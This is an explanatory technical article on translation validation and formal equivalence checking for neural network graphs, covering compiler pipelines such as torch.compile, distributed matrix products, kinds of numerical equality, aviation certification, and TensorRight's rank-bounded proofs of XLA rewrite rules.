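# Translation validation and formal equivalence checking for neural network graphs

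## How neural networks are compiled, and three ways to check the result

Translation validation and formal equivalence checking are methods for proving that two programs compute the same thing. They matter for neural networks because the program that runs a deployed network is rarely the one its designers wrote. Designers describe the network in Python. Compilers, engineers and AI systems then rewrite that description for speed, divide the work among many processors and translate it into instructions for a particular chip. Each step should preserve what the network computes, but a mistake in any of them can produce wrong numbers with no error message.

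A network computes on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A tensor's shape lists its size along each dimension, so a table with 512 rows and 64 columns has shape 512 × 64. Operators, such as addition or matrix multiplication, take tensors as input and produce tensors as output. A computation graph represents each operator as a node and each tensor that passes between operators as an edge. The reference graph serves as the specification. The deployed graph is the optimised, distributed or compiled version meant to run in production.

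### One attention layer, from Python to machine code

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, the words or word fragments of a text. For $n$ tokens the layer receives three tensors of shape $n \times d$, the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1. In PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, an attention layer takes about a dozen lines. The version in *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compiling attention, multiplies $Q$ by the transpose of $K$, scales the scores, blanks out some positions if the caller supplied a mask, applies softmax and multiplies by $V$.

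PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, starts by tracing. Its front end, TorchDynamo, analyses the Python bytecode and records the tensor operations in an "FX graph", PyTorch's computation graph. As *Trident* (2026) explains, the graph holds only the path that this call took. For example, if an `if` statement applies a mask only when the caller passes one, and the caller passes none, the graph contains neither the `if` statement nor a masking node. TorchDynamo therefore stores guards with the graph, which are conditions such as "there is no mask" or "the input has this shape". If a later call doesn't satisfy the guards of any stored graph, TorchDynamo traces again. TorchDynamo cannot trace some Python code, so it splits the graph in two and the ordinary Python interpreter runs the code in between. *GraphMend* (2025) tries to remove these breaks by rewriting the source.

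The FX graph is the first of several intermediate representations, which are program forms between the source and the machine code. *Flint* (2026) describes graph passes as adding, removing, changing or reordering the graph's nodes. TorchInductor, the default back end, then breaks operators into a small set of primitives, writes those as loops and decides which loops to fuse. Fusion puts several operators into one kernel, so intermediate results stay in the chip's fast memory. The saving is large for attention because the score matrix for 8,192 tokens has 67 million entries.

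Softmax stands in the way of fusing the whole layer. Exponentials overflow easily, so a stable implementation first finds the largest score in the row, subtracts it from every score, and only then adds up the exponentials. That takes two passes over the row. The "online" version needs one. It keeps a running maximum $m$ and a running total $t$, and for each new score $x_j$ it computes

$$m_j = \max(m_{j-1}, x_j), \qquad t_j = t_{j-1}\,e^{m_{j-1}-m_j} + e^{x_j-m_j}.$$

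The factor $e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}$ replaces the old maximum with the new one in every exponential already added, so by induction $t_j$ is the correct total for the scores read so far. For the scores 1 and 3, the first step gives a maximum of 1 and a total of 1, and the second gives a maximum of 3 and a total of $e^{-2}+1$, matching the two-pass result. You et al. built this rewrite into TorchInductor, which can then turn the entire layer into a single kernel. Unmodified TorchInductor instead searches the graph for the standard attention pattern and substitutes a hand-written kernel. Either way, the deployed program no longer resembles the formula, although it computes the same function on real numbers and differs only in rounding.

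Layout changes are less visible. A compiler may store $K$ column by column, or in blocks, so that the hardware reads neighbouring addresses. The values stay the same, but every address calculation changes, and an error in any of them can make the program read the wrong number.

A large model also needs more than one GPU. An attention layer usually contains many heads, independent copies of the formula above, and a multi-device plan can give each GPU some of them. A final matrix $W$ combines the heads. With two GPUs that hold head outputs $H_1$ and $H_2$ and the matching rows $W_1$ and $W_2$, each GPU computes one product and a communication step adds the results:

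$$[H_1\;\;H_2]\begin{bmatrix}W_1\\W_2\end{bmatrix} = H_1W_1 + H_2W_2.$$

If the plan omits the addition or includes it twice, all the shapes still match but the output is wrong. Engineers often lower the precision as well. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, one third becomes 0.333984375. Fusion, layout changes and splitting can all preserve the function exactly on real numbers, but lowering the precision cannot, so a check needs an explicit limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

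TorchInductor then writes its GPU kernels in Triton, a language whose programs operate on tiles, small rectangles of a tensor. In the fused attention kernel, each block of GPU threads computes some tiles of the score matrix and uses them to update the output. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) instead trains language models to write Triton kernels and compares the kernels' speed with torch.compile. On Google's TPUs, *TorchTPU* (2026) bypasses Triton and turns the whole FX graph into one program in StableHLO, another intermediate representation.

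The Triton compiler translates a kernel into PTX through LLVM, a compiler framework that many programming languages share. NVIDIA likens PTX to the assembly language of its GPU platform, but PTX is the instruction set of a hypothetical processor, so no chip executes it. Another tool, ptxas, translates PTX into machine code for one GPU generation. NVIDIA says ptxas "behaves more like a compiler" than an ordinary assembler, so optimisation can also go wrong in this last step.

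### Testing, translation validation and verified compilers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, collected 116 confirmed cases of such errors, in which torch.compile produced wrong outputs without any warning. One of them prevented the language model OLMo from converging during training. The largest group, 21.6%, involved in-place operations, which overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one. Typically, the compiler did not correctly track which tensors share memory. The attention code above contains an in-place operation when it scales the scores with `*=`. Another 18 bugs arose during graph capture, before a graph existed to check.

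The usual defence against compiler bugs is testing. According to *TorchProbe* (Su, Geng and colleagues, 2023), a correct compiler guarantees that for every program $P$ and every input $x$ on which $P$ runs validly, the compiled program returns what $P$ returns. A test checks this for one pair $(P, x)$. Their tool found twenty unknown bugs by rewriting seed programs into equivalent but more convoluted ones. However, a passed test establishes agreement only for the pair tested, and existing test generators miss most of the bugs that Li and colleagues collected. When the compiler changes, its developers run the tests again, which takes little effort.

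At the other extreme, one can prove the compiler itself correct. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman objected that even a minor change to the compiler then requires redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the design. They proposed checking each run of the compiler instead. An analyser takes the source program and the compiled program. If it can show that the compiled program correctly implements the source, it writes a proof script, which a much simpler program checks. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

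Their demonstration used a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for embedded control systems, to C. One SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down to 1 and reads the next. Each count is a single step in SIGNAL but takes several instructions in C. The proof shows that the variables' values at one chosen location in the C loop, recorded each time execution reaches it, form a sequence that the SIGNAL program allows.

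In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the idea to GCC, a production C compiler, by comparing the program before and after each optimisation pass. The validator had 10,500 lines of code, about the size of one GCC pass, and it handled the compilation of GCC itself and the Linux kernel. It had two drawbacks that the method still has. Validating a pass took about four times as long as running it, and the validator sometimes rejected correct code because it could not reconstruct what the optimiser had done. For some optimisations, it raised false alarms on about 10% of functions.

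Necula's experience also qualifies the 1998 argument. A validator does not depend on how the compiler works internally, but it must include the algebraic identities that the compiler exploits. If the compiler starts to use a new identity, somebody has to add it to the validator, and Necula expected most of the maintenance to be of this kind. This takes less work than a new compiler proof, and neglecting it causes false alarms rather than letting wrong code pass.

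*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the best-known descendant, checks functions in LLVM's intermediate representation before and after optimisation, with no changes to LLVM. It checks for refinement, which means that for every input, the optimised function may show only behaviours that the original allowed. Where the original has exactly one behaviour, refinement is equality. Running Alive2 over LLVM's unit tests exposed 47 new bugs. Some arose because the language specification was vague about how one common instruction treats undefined values, and different parts of LLVM relied on different readings. No proof can begin until somebody settles such questions, and the project led to eight patches to LLVM's language reference.

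A bug in LLVM's translation to ARM machine code shows what validation adds to testing. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes code that loads a 16-byte vector, replaces the byte at a given index and stores the vector back. The compiler had reduced this to one instruction that writes a single byte at the start address plus the index. This is correct for indices 0 to 15, so every test with such an index passes. For a larger index, the source program only produces a useless vector, but the compiled program overwrites unrelated memory. A validator finds this case because it checks all indices at once. The paper's tool found 45 previously unknown miscompilations.

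It is also feasible to prove the compiler itself correct. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly code. CompCert comes with a proof that whenever it accepts a source program $S$ and outputs code $C$, $C$ behaves as $S$ prescribes. Users therefore don't have to check each compilation, and they see no false alarms. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, since how much a compiler accepts is a matter of quality, not correctness. Developing CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now named Rocq), with more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler algorithm. The compiled code ran about 12% slower than code from GCC at its second optimisation level.

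Leroy also weakened the objection that proofs make a design hard to change. Each compiler pass has its own proof, so a change to one pass need not affect the others. A pass can also combine both methods. Register allocation, which assigns a program's many temporary values to the chip's few registers, uses a heuristic that is hard to prove correct, but it is easy to check that no two values needed at the same time share a register. CompCert runs the unproved heuristic, checks the result with a checker that has been proved correct, and aborts if the check fails. This gives the same guarantee as a verified pass, and developers can replace the heuristic without changing any proofs.

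Much neural-network code has no compiler to verify. When a person or a language model writes a kernel directly, only the kernel and the operators it replaces are available, but these are enough for equivalence checking. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) took this approach to specialised chips in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*. They proved that the commands driving an accelerator compute the same layer as the original code, without using any record of how the correspondence was found. Their hardest proof covered 29 loops and needed guidance from a user.

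### Sound, complete, and the tools that do the proving

A checker is sound if, given its stated assumptions, it never declares two different programs equivalent. It is complete if it succeeds on every equivalent pair in its stated class. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every pair is sound and one that accepts every pair is complete. No checker can have both for all programs, because program equivalence is undecidable, so sound validators must sometimes reject correct code. Alive2 instead aims for zero false alarms and unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so its approval does not rule out errors that first appear in a later iteration.

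One small optimisation can illustrate the four tools that recur in this field. Attention scales the $n \times n$ score matrix by $s = 1/\sqrt{d}$. Scaling $Q$ beforehand takes fewer multiplications when there are more tokens than columns in $Q$. For vectors of length two, the reference computes $(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\,s$ and the optimised version computes $(q_1s)\,k_1 + (q_2s)\,k_2$.

A tool obtains those formulas by symbolic execution. It runs each program with the variables $q_1$, $q_2$, $k_1$, $k_2$ and $s$ in place of numbers, so that every assignment builds a larger expression and the output is a formula valid for all inputs. At a branch, it must follow both sides and record the condition for each. Loops are harder, but the tool can unroll them or look for an invariant, a relation that holds on every iteration. Bansal (2022), in *Equivalence Checking as the Backbone of Compiler Development*,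 runs two loops in lockstep and searches for relations such as "the counter in the C program equals register 1 in the assembly".

An SMT solver searches for values that make the two formulas differ. Over the real numbers there are none, so the solver reports that this condition is unsatisfiable, which means the programs are equal on all real inputs. If the optimiser had failed to scale $q_2$, the solver would return a counterexample, such as $q_1 = k_1 = 0$, $q_2 = k_2 = 1$ and $s = 2$, where the reference gives 2 and the faulty version gives 1.

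An e-graph gets the same result by rewriting. It stores both expressions and all their subexpressions, and groups those known to be equal. The rule $(x+y)\,s = xs + ys$ puts the reference in the same group as $(q_1k_1)\,s + (q_2k_2)\,s$. The rule $(xy)\,s = (xs)\,y$ then merges $(q_1k_1)\,s$ with $(q_1s)\,k_1$, and likewise for the second term. Sums of equal parts are equal, so the reference and the optimised version end up in one group. Rewriting deletes nothing, so the order of the rules does not matter, but if a needed rule is missing, the two expressions stay in separate groups even though they are equal.

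A proof assistant can be used to prove that $\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_ik_i\right)s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (q_is)\,k_i$ for vectors of every length $d$. The user states this theorem and proposes induction on $d$. For $d = 0$, both sides are zero. In the induction step, the distributive law separates the last term, and the induction hypothesis shows that the remaining sums are equal. The software turns these instructions into a complete proof, and a small kernel (the core of the proof assistant, not a GPU kernel) checks every inference, so an error in the code that constructs the proof cannot make a false theorem pass.

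## What it means for two graphs to compute the same thing

The two versions of the scaled attention score took the same variables and each returned one number, so their outputs could be compared directly. Real graphs rarely have such closely matching inputs and outputs. The reference graph may take one weight matrix where the deployed graph takes two halves on separate GPUs, and it may return one tensor where the deployed graph returns four. A claim of equivalence must therefore state how the inputs, weights and outputs correspond.

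### The claim and its maps

Let $f(x, w)$ be the output of the reference graph for input $x$ and weights $w$, and let $g$ be the deployed graph. An input map $\alpha$ arranges $x$ in the form that $g$ expects, a weight map $\omega$ does the same for $w$, and an output map $\beta$ reassembles the results. The graphs are equivalent on a set $D$ of allowed inputs if

$$\beta\big(g(\alpha(x),\,\omega(w))\big) = f(x, w) \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } w.$$

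The maps are fixed in advance and do not depend on the values in $x$. A proof that holds for every $w$ remains valid after retraining. Some optimisations, such as deleting a row of weights that is all zero, are correct only for particular weights. In those cases, the equivalence claim must specify those weights.

The set $D$ excludes inputs for which the reference has no meaningful output. For example, if a mask hides every position in a row of attention scores, softmax divides zero by zero. But if the conditions on the input are so strict that nothing satisfies them, every program passes. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) guards against this when proving GPU kernels equivalent to PyTorch code. Its theorem has the form "if memory holds $x$ in the agreed places, the kernel finishes and the agreed output region holds $f(x)$", and it also proves that for every allowed $x$, some state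 of memory satisfies the "if" part. The theorem covers every initial state of memory that holds the input, so a kernel cannot rely on values left by another program. The task fixes the memory layout before anyone writes the kernel, so whoever writes it cannot choose convenient maps.

A wrong map can make a valid proof useless. Suppose the weight map transposes a square matrix, but the code that loads the weights does not. The equation holds for the transposed matrix and the shapes match, but the running system gives wrong answers.

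An output map can also be too powerful. If $g$ returns its inputs and weights unchanged and $\beta$ computes the whole network, the equation holds even though $g$ has done nothing. *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the maps. The user supplies the input map, and the tool searches for an output map that may only rearrange tensor elements or combine results from several devices, for instance by adding them. The paper treats any need for further computation as a sign of a bug.

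### A matrix product on two devices

Take

$$A = \begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{bmatrix},\quad B = \begin{bmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{bmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{bmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{bmatrix}.$$

To split the product along its inner dimension, as in the two-GPU attention layer, the input map gives device 1 the first column of $A$ and the first row of $B$, and gives device 2 the rest. The devices compute

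$$P_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1\\3\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}5&6\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}5&6\\15&18\end{bmatrix}, \qquad P_2 = \begin{bmatrix}2\\4\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}7&8\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}14&16\\28&32\end{bmatrix}.$$

A communication step adds them and gives both devices the sum, which is $AB$. The output map can then take the result from either device.

Without the communication step, device 1 returns $P_1$, which has 5 where the answer is 19, so the equivalence claim is false with the same output map. This mistake is easy to make in practice. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao et al., 2025) gives an example from training code in which a helper function checks whether the devices need to add their results. If it wrongly returns "false", the program skips the addition.

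The faulty plan passes if the output map is "add the two results", because $P_1 + P_2$ is still $AB$. Wang and colleagues' definition allows this map. Their tool returns the map it found, so the user can see that the results still have to be added, but somebody has to check that the code reading the outputs adds them.

If the missing sum is in the middle of a network, adding the partial results later may not correct the error. Suppose the next operator is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the 2 in $A$ is $-2$ instead. The top-left entries of the partial products are then 5 and $-14$. The reference adds them before applying ReLU and gets $\text{ReLU}(-9) = 0$. Without the communication step, each device applies ReLU to its own entry, leaving 5 and 0, which add up to 5.

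Some bugs prevent the devices from computing values that the output map needs. Wang and colleagues describe a bug at ByteDance in which engineers split both the input rows and the expert weights across devices, when each device needed a full copy of the weights. With the matrices above, device 1 would multiply the first row of $A$ by the first column of $B$ and get 19, and device 2 would get 50. Neither device would compute the other two entries of the product, 22 and 43. In ByteDance's model the bug did not change the size of any intermediate tensor, so a shape check could not detect it.

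### Four kinds of equality

The equals sign in the claim can have four meanings.

| Kind of equality | Condition for every allowed input |
|---|---|
| Bit for bit | Both programs return the same bits |
| Over real arithmetic | Both programs return the same values if every operation is exact |
| Within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ | No output number differs by more than $\varepsilon$ |
| Same decision | Both outputs lead to the same choice, such as the same next token |

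Bit-for-bit equality implies equality within any tolerance, and it implies the same decision if both systems choose by the same deterministic rule. It does not imply equality over real arithmetic. For example, $\max(x, 1)$ and $\max(x, 1) + 10^{-20}$ differ for every real $x$, but in 32-bit floating point they return identical bits for every $x$ because rounding removes the tiny term.

Equality over real arithmetic implies none of the other three. For example, suppose a reference program and a deployed program both multiply the row $(1,\ 10^8,\ -10^8)$ by a column of ones in 32-bit arithmetic. The reference adds from left to right. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so $1 + 10^8$ rounds to $10^8$ and the reference returns 0. The deployed program puts the first term on device 1 and the other two on device 2, so device 2 gets 0 and the total is 1, which is the exact answer.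 Multiplying the row by 1,000 also multiplies the difference between the two results by 1,000, so no fixed tolerance covers all inputs. If the result is one token's score and a rival token scores 0.5, the two programs choose different tokens.

Deriving a tolerance from equality in real arithmetic requires a bound on each program's rounding error. If two programs are equal in real arithmetic and their rounding errors are at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, their outputs differ by at most $e_1 + e_2$.

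A tolerance does not guarantee the same decision either. If the reference gives two tokens the scores 2.00 and 1.99 and the deployed graph gives them 1.99 and 2.00, each score has moved by only 0.01, but the chosen token has changed. Scores can also be far apart and still select the same token, as $(2, 1)$ and $(200, 100)$ do. Tolerances also add up. If each of ten compiler passes stays within $\varepsilon$ of the one before, the final output may be $10\varepsilon$ from the reference. If every pass preserves one of the other three kinds of equality, the whole sequence preserves it too.

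A program can fail a test of bit-for-bit equality even when compared with itself. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran trained image networks on 75 platforms and found that the same model and input gave different results on different platforms, and sometimes on repeated runs on one platform. Lu et al. and Zhang et al. instead prove equality over real arithmetic. This distinguishes a missing sum from harmless rounding, which is difficult to do by comparing numerical outputs, but other methods are needed to determine the size of the rounding error.

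### Exact and approximate copies in aviation

Aircraft makers have to choose among these kinds of equality because they train a network on one computer and run it on another. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says applicants should state the tolerances for comparing the deployed model's outputs with the trained model's, list the properties that must be preserved, and verify that no conversion or optimisation has adversely altered them. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. If an optimisation does affect behaviour or performance, the applicant must move it back into the learning process and verify it there.

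The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the draft requires the trained model to keep its performance when moved to the aircraft's hardware and software, and engineers can judge how faithful the copy is only after integrating it into the larger system. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's committee presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment, and it excludes the two most critical assurance levels. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

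Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider the requirements open to interpretation. "Semantics preservation" could mean the same numbers or only the same classification. They propose four levels of detail for describing a model:

- Level 0 gives the mathematical formulas.
- Level 1 adds the number formats and what happens on overflow.
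- Level 2 adds the order of every scalar operation and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential.
- Level 3 adds the hardware's part: which values stay in registers, which arithmetic units do the work and how they round.

Only a level 3 match gives a bit-for-bit copy. Even ONNX, a widely used file format for exchanging networks, does not meet level 1, because it records number formats but not what an operation should do when its result is out of range.

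Their alternative derives a tolerance from the accuracy the application needs. Suppose the application allows an error of at most $R$ on the test set, and the trained model's error is $E$. If the deployed model's outputs differ from the trained model's by at most $R - E$, the triangle inequality keeps the deployed model's error within $R$. For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, which leaves a margin of a little under 0.45. Other accuracy measures gave smaller margins, the smallest being 0.008 for $R^2$, the share of the variation the model explains. On 4,288 test inputs, 32-bit code on an embedded processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007. A 16-bit floating-point version differed by 0.003 and passed, while bfloat16 differed by 0.02 and failed.

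The margin of 0.008 is probably too generous. Its formula uses the model's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel. In the worst case, the deployment differences make every error larger, and the effect depends on the average absolute error, which is about three times as large as the signed average. Using the absolute error reduces the margin to roughly 0.003, which puts the 16-bit version on the borderline. The comparison also covers only the test inputs. Valot and colleagues leave to future research a proof that the margin always holds.

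### Why equivalence is undecidable in general and easier for neural networks

No tool can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, even when both programs always finish. For any program $P$, let $g(n)$ run $P$ for $n$ steps and return 1 if $P$ has halted by then and 0 otherwise, and let $f(n)$ always return 0. Both $f$ and $g$ always finish, and they agree for every $n$ exactly when $P$ never halts. A tool that could decide equivalence for all such pairs could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

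This argument needs a loop whose length depends on the input. Many neural graphs have no such loop, because all their shapes are fixed. If no branch depends on the data either, symbolic execution yields one formula for each output entry, so a 2 × 2 matrix product becomes four formulas. Networks also use few kinds of operators, such as matrix multiplication, softmax and normalisation, so a checker can cover many models with a small set of definitions and rules. Lu and colleagues call the general problem intractable, but they can limit their work to valid networks and the few ways engineers actually divide them.

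Once the shapes are fixed, the problem often becomes decidable in principle. Two 2 × 2 matrices of 32-bit numbers have $2^{256}$ possible values, which is finite but far too many to test. Over the real numbers, Alfred Tarski's procedure decides equality for any fixed graphs built from addition, multiplication and maximum, but its running time grows too fast for whole models. It also does not cover the exponential in softmax. A checker can treat the exponential as an unknown function and assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is sound, but it cannot prove $e^a e^b = e^{a+b}$ unless someone adds that identity as a rule.

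Production language models break several of these simplifying conditions. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. With eight experts and two per token, there are 28 possible choices for one token and 614,656 for four tokens, so checking each combination separately quickly becomes impractical. Routing also magnifies rounding errors. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different expert and change the output by a large amount.

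A cache makes a graph's output depend on earlier calls. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of previous tokens to avoid recomputing them. The reference may take the whole text at once, while the deployed graph takes one new token and the cache. Proving them equal requires the invariant that the cache holds exactly the keys and values the reference would compute for the text so far. The proof must show that the invariant holds for the empty cache, and that each step preserves it and returns the reference's output for the new token.

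When a program samples tokens, equivalence can mean that two versions give each token the same probability. A stricter definition treats the random number as part of the input and requires the same token for every value of it. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. One version chooses A when $u < 0.6$ and B otherwise, while another chooses B when $u < 0.4$ and A otherwise. Both produce the right probabilities, but for $u = 0.3$ the first returns A and the second returns B, so they meet only the first definition.

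Finally, text length varies between requests. A checker that unrolls loops proves equivalence for one length at a time, so a proof for 512 tokens does not cover 513. If the deployed plan divides the tokens into two equal halves, it could fail at an odd length such as 513.

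## Proving a compiler's rewrite rules for tensors of every size

One way to avoid a separate proof for each text length is to prove the compiler's rewrite rules instead of its output. A rewrite rule has a left side, a right side and often a precondition. For example, XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks, has a rule that replaces a dynamic slice with an ordinary slice:

$$\text{dynamic-slice}(Y, B, L) \Rightarrow \text{slice}(Y, B', E, P) \quad \text{if } B' = B,\; E - B' = L,\; P = 1.$$

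The left side copies $L$ consecutive elements of $Y$, starting at position $B$. The right side copies every $P$-th element from position $B'$ up to, but not including, position $E$. For $B = 2$ and $L = 3$, both sides copy positions 2, 3 and 4. With $P = 2$, the right side would skip position 3.

XLA's algebraic simplifier, a pass that runs in every compilation, looks for subgraphs that match the left side of a rewrite rule, checks the rule's precondition and substitutes the right side. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counted 175 rules in the simplifier, none of them verified. XLA's developers relied on unit tests and kept the preconditions narrow. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) reported that TensorFlow had about 200 rules, in 53,000 lines of code, and introduced an optimiser that generates rules automatically instead. According to *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality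 Saturation* (2021), TASO proves each generated rule from axioms about the operators. However, *TensorRight* points out that TASO checked the axioms themselves only on small tensors of fixed size. Its proofs for larger tensors therefore rest on the untested assumption that the axioms hold at those sizes too.

A single proof of a rule can cover every later use, because if both sides return the same tensor, replacing one with the other leaves the input of every later operator unchanged. But each use also depends on conditions that the proof doesn't establish: the subgraph must match the left side, the precondition must hold, and the compiler must build the right side correctly and keep any intermediate tensor that another part of the graph still uses.

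### A language for tensors with any number of axes

A tensor's dimensions are also called axes, and its rank is the number of axes it has. Most of XLA's rules should hold at every rank, and a proof for one rank may not carry over to the next. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a false rule. Its left side keeps the first half of each axis, rounded up, while its right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose index is at least 1 on all axes. For the vector $(a, b, c)$, the left side keeps $(a, b)$, the right side keeps $(a, c)$, and both end with $(a, 0)$. The rule holds for vectors of every length, but it fails for matrices:

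$$\begin{bmatrix}a&b&c\\d&e&f\\g&h&i\end{bmatrix} \;\text{ gives }\; \begin{bmatrix}a&b\\d&0\end{bmatrix} \text{ on the left and } \begin{bmatrix}a&c\\g&0\end{bmatrix} \text{ on the right.}$$

In TensorRight's rule language, a tensor has a few "aggregated axes", each standing for a group of any number of ordinary axes that the rule treats alike. A setting such as a start position or a padding width holds one number for each axis in the group, and a rule can combine settings only axis by axis. Some groups must have the same number of axes. For example, the rule $(A + A^\top)^\top \Rightarrow A + A^\top$ makes sense only if the two groups swapped by the transpose have equal numbers of axes. The user puts such groups in the same "rank class".

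The language defines each operator by a formula for the output element at any position and the conditions under which the operator is valid. A rule is correct if, whenever its precondition holds and its left side is valid, its right side is also valid and has the same shape and elements.

### One rule in full

The operator $\text{pad}(Y, l)$ adds $l$ zeros at the start of each axis. If $l$ is negative, it removes elements instead. With positions counted from 0, its output at position $a$ is

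$$\text{pad}(Y, l)[a] = \begin{cases} Y[a - l] & \text{if } a \ge l \text{ on every axis,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule merges two paddings into one:

$$\text{pad}(\text{pad}(Y, l_1), l_2) \Rightarrow \text{pad}(Y, l_1 + l_2) \quad \text{if } l_1 \ge 0 \text{ and } l_2 \ge 0.$$

An axis of size $s$ has size $s + l_1 + l_2$ on both sides, so the shapes agree. Symbolic execution at an arbitrary position $a$ gives:

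- left side: $Y[a - l_1 - l_2]$ if $a \ge l_2$ and $a - l_2 \ge l_1$, otherwise 0
- right side: $Y[a - l_1 - l_2]$ if $a \ge l_1 + l_2$, otherwise 0

The second condition on the left is the same as the condition on the right, so the two sides can differ only where $a \ge l_1 + l_2$ holds on every axis but $a \ge l_2$ fails on some axis. On that axis $l_1$ would have to be negative, which the precondition rules out.

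The rule is false without the precondition. For $Y = (a, b, c)$, $l_1 = -1$ and $l_2 = 1$, the left side removes the first element and then adds a zero, which gives $(0, b, c)$. The right side pads by $-1 + 1 = 0$ and returns $(a, b, c)$. However, the precondition is stricter than necessary. If $l_2$ is negative, $a \ge l_2$ holds at every position, so $l_1 \ge 0$ is enough.

TensorRight sends this comparison to an SMT solver. The sizes, positions and paddings are integer variables with no upper limit, and $Y$ is an unknown function from positions to values. One query therefore covers vectors of every length, and another covers matrices of every size.

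### From infinitely many ranks to a few queries

That leaves infinitely many ranks. Arora and colleagues prove that above a certain rank, any counterexample can lose an axis and remain a counterexample.

A counterexample consists of a tensor, the operator settings and an output position where the two sides differ. The outputs at that position depend on conditions such as $a \ge l_2$, each of which must hold on every axis, and on the elements that the rule reads from the tensor. Now remove one axis. A condition that was true stays true. A false condition might become true, if it failed only on the removed axis, so the proof keeps one axis on which it fails. Similarly, if two reads returned different values, they came from different positions, and the proof keeps one axis on which those positions differ. For $m$ conditions and $n$ reads from one tensor, this means keeping at most

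$$m + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

axes. If there are more axes than this, at least one is spare. Removing it changes neither the conditions nor the values read, so the two sides still differ.

The precondition must also remain true when an axis is removed. TensorRight ensures this by building preconditions from requirements on every axis, joined by "and" and "or" but never negated. A precondition such as "at least one axis has padding" could become false if the removed axis were the only one with padding.

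Let $k$ be this bound, or 1 if the formula gives 0. Every counterexample with more than $k$ axes shrinks to one with $k$, so a rule that holds for $k$ axes holds for any larger number, and the solver only has to check ranks 1 to $k$. The padding rule has two distinct conditions and one read, so $k = 2$. The false slicing rule has one condition and two reads, so $k$ is also 2, and the check at rank 2 finds the error. A rule with several rank classes must be checked for every combination of ranks up to their bounds, but 110 of the 115 rules that TensorRight proved needed only one combination.

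The solver cannot write out a sum of unknown length, so TensorRight tries to show that both sides of a rule add up the same values. The user proposes how to pair the terms, and the solver checks that the pairing is one-to-one and that paired terms are equal. This worked for 13 of 17 rules with sums or similar reductions. In three others, the two sides had different numbers of terms, so no such pairing existed. In the last, the solver could not confirm the pairing. The user has to complete those four proofs by hand.

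### Results on XLA

TensorRight could express 121 of the 175 rules and proved 115 of them, 108 in less than a second each.

| Type of rule | In XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element by element, basic arithmetic | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Element by element, functions such as exp and power | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums and other reductions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Dependent on data layout | 29 | 0 | 0 |
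| Other | 58 | 54 | 52 |

In the same comparison, TASO could express 14 rules and proved 6. PET, an optimiser that uses statistical tests, could express 18 and verified 16. Both results hold only for tensors of fixed size. Neither tool supports preconditions, which 61 of XLA's rules have.

More than half of the 54 rules that TensorRight could not express depend on data layout, mostly through the reshape operator. Reshaping a 2 × 3 matrix into a vector moves the element at $(i, j)$ to position $3i + j$. This position depends on both axes together, but TensorRight's language and its rank bound rely on handling each axis separately. Other rules use operators that the solvers do not support, such as logarithms, or that TensorRight did not implement, such as gather and scatter, which read and write at positions listed in another tensor. Of the six rules that TensorRight expressed but did not prove,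 three timed out, mainly because of division and remainder, and three needed facts about sums that TensorRight lacks.

A prover can also help developers relax rules that are too restrictive. One XLA rule absorbs padding into the convolution that follows it, but it doesn't apply if the padding also puts zeros between elements. In a source code comment, the developers say they "cowardly refuse to think about it". Arora and colleagues worked out the general case and proved it with TensorRight. If the convolution spaces its inputs $S$ positions apart, $p$ zeros at the start become $S \times p$ zeros, and $q$ zeros between neighbours increase the spacing to $S + S \times q$.

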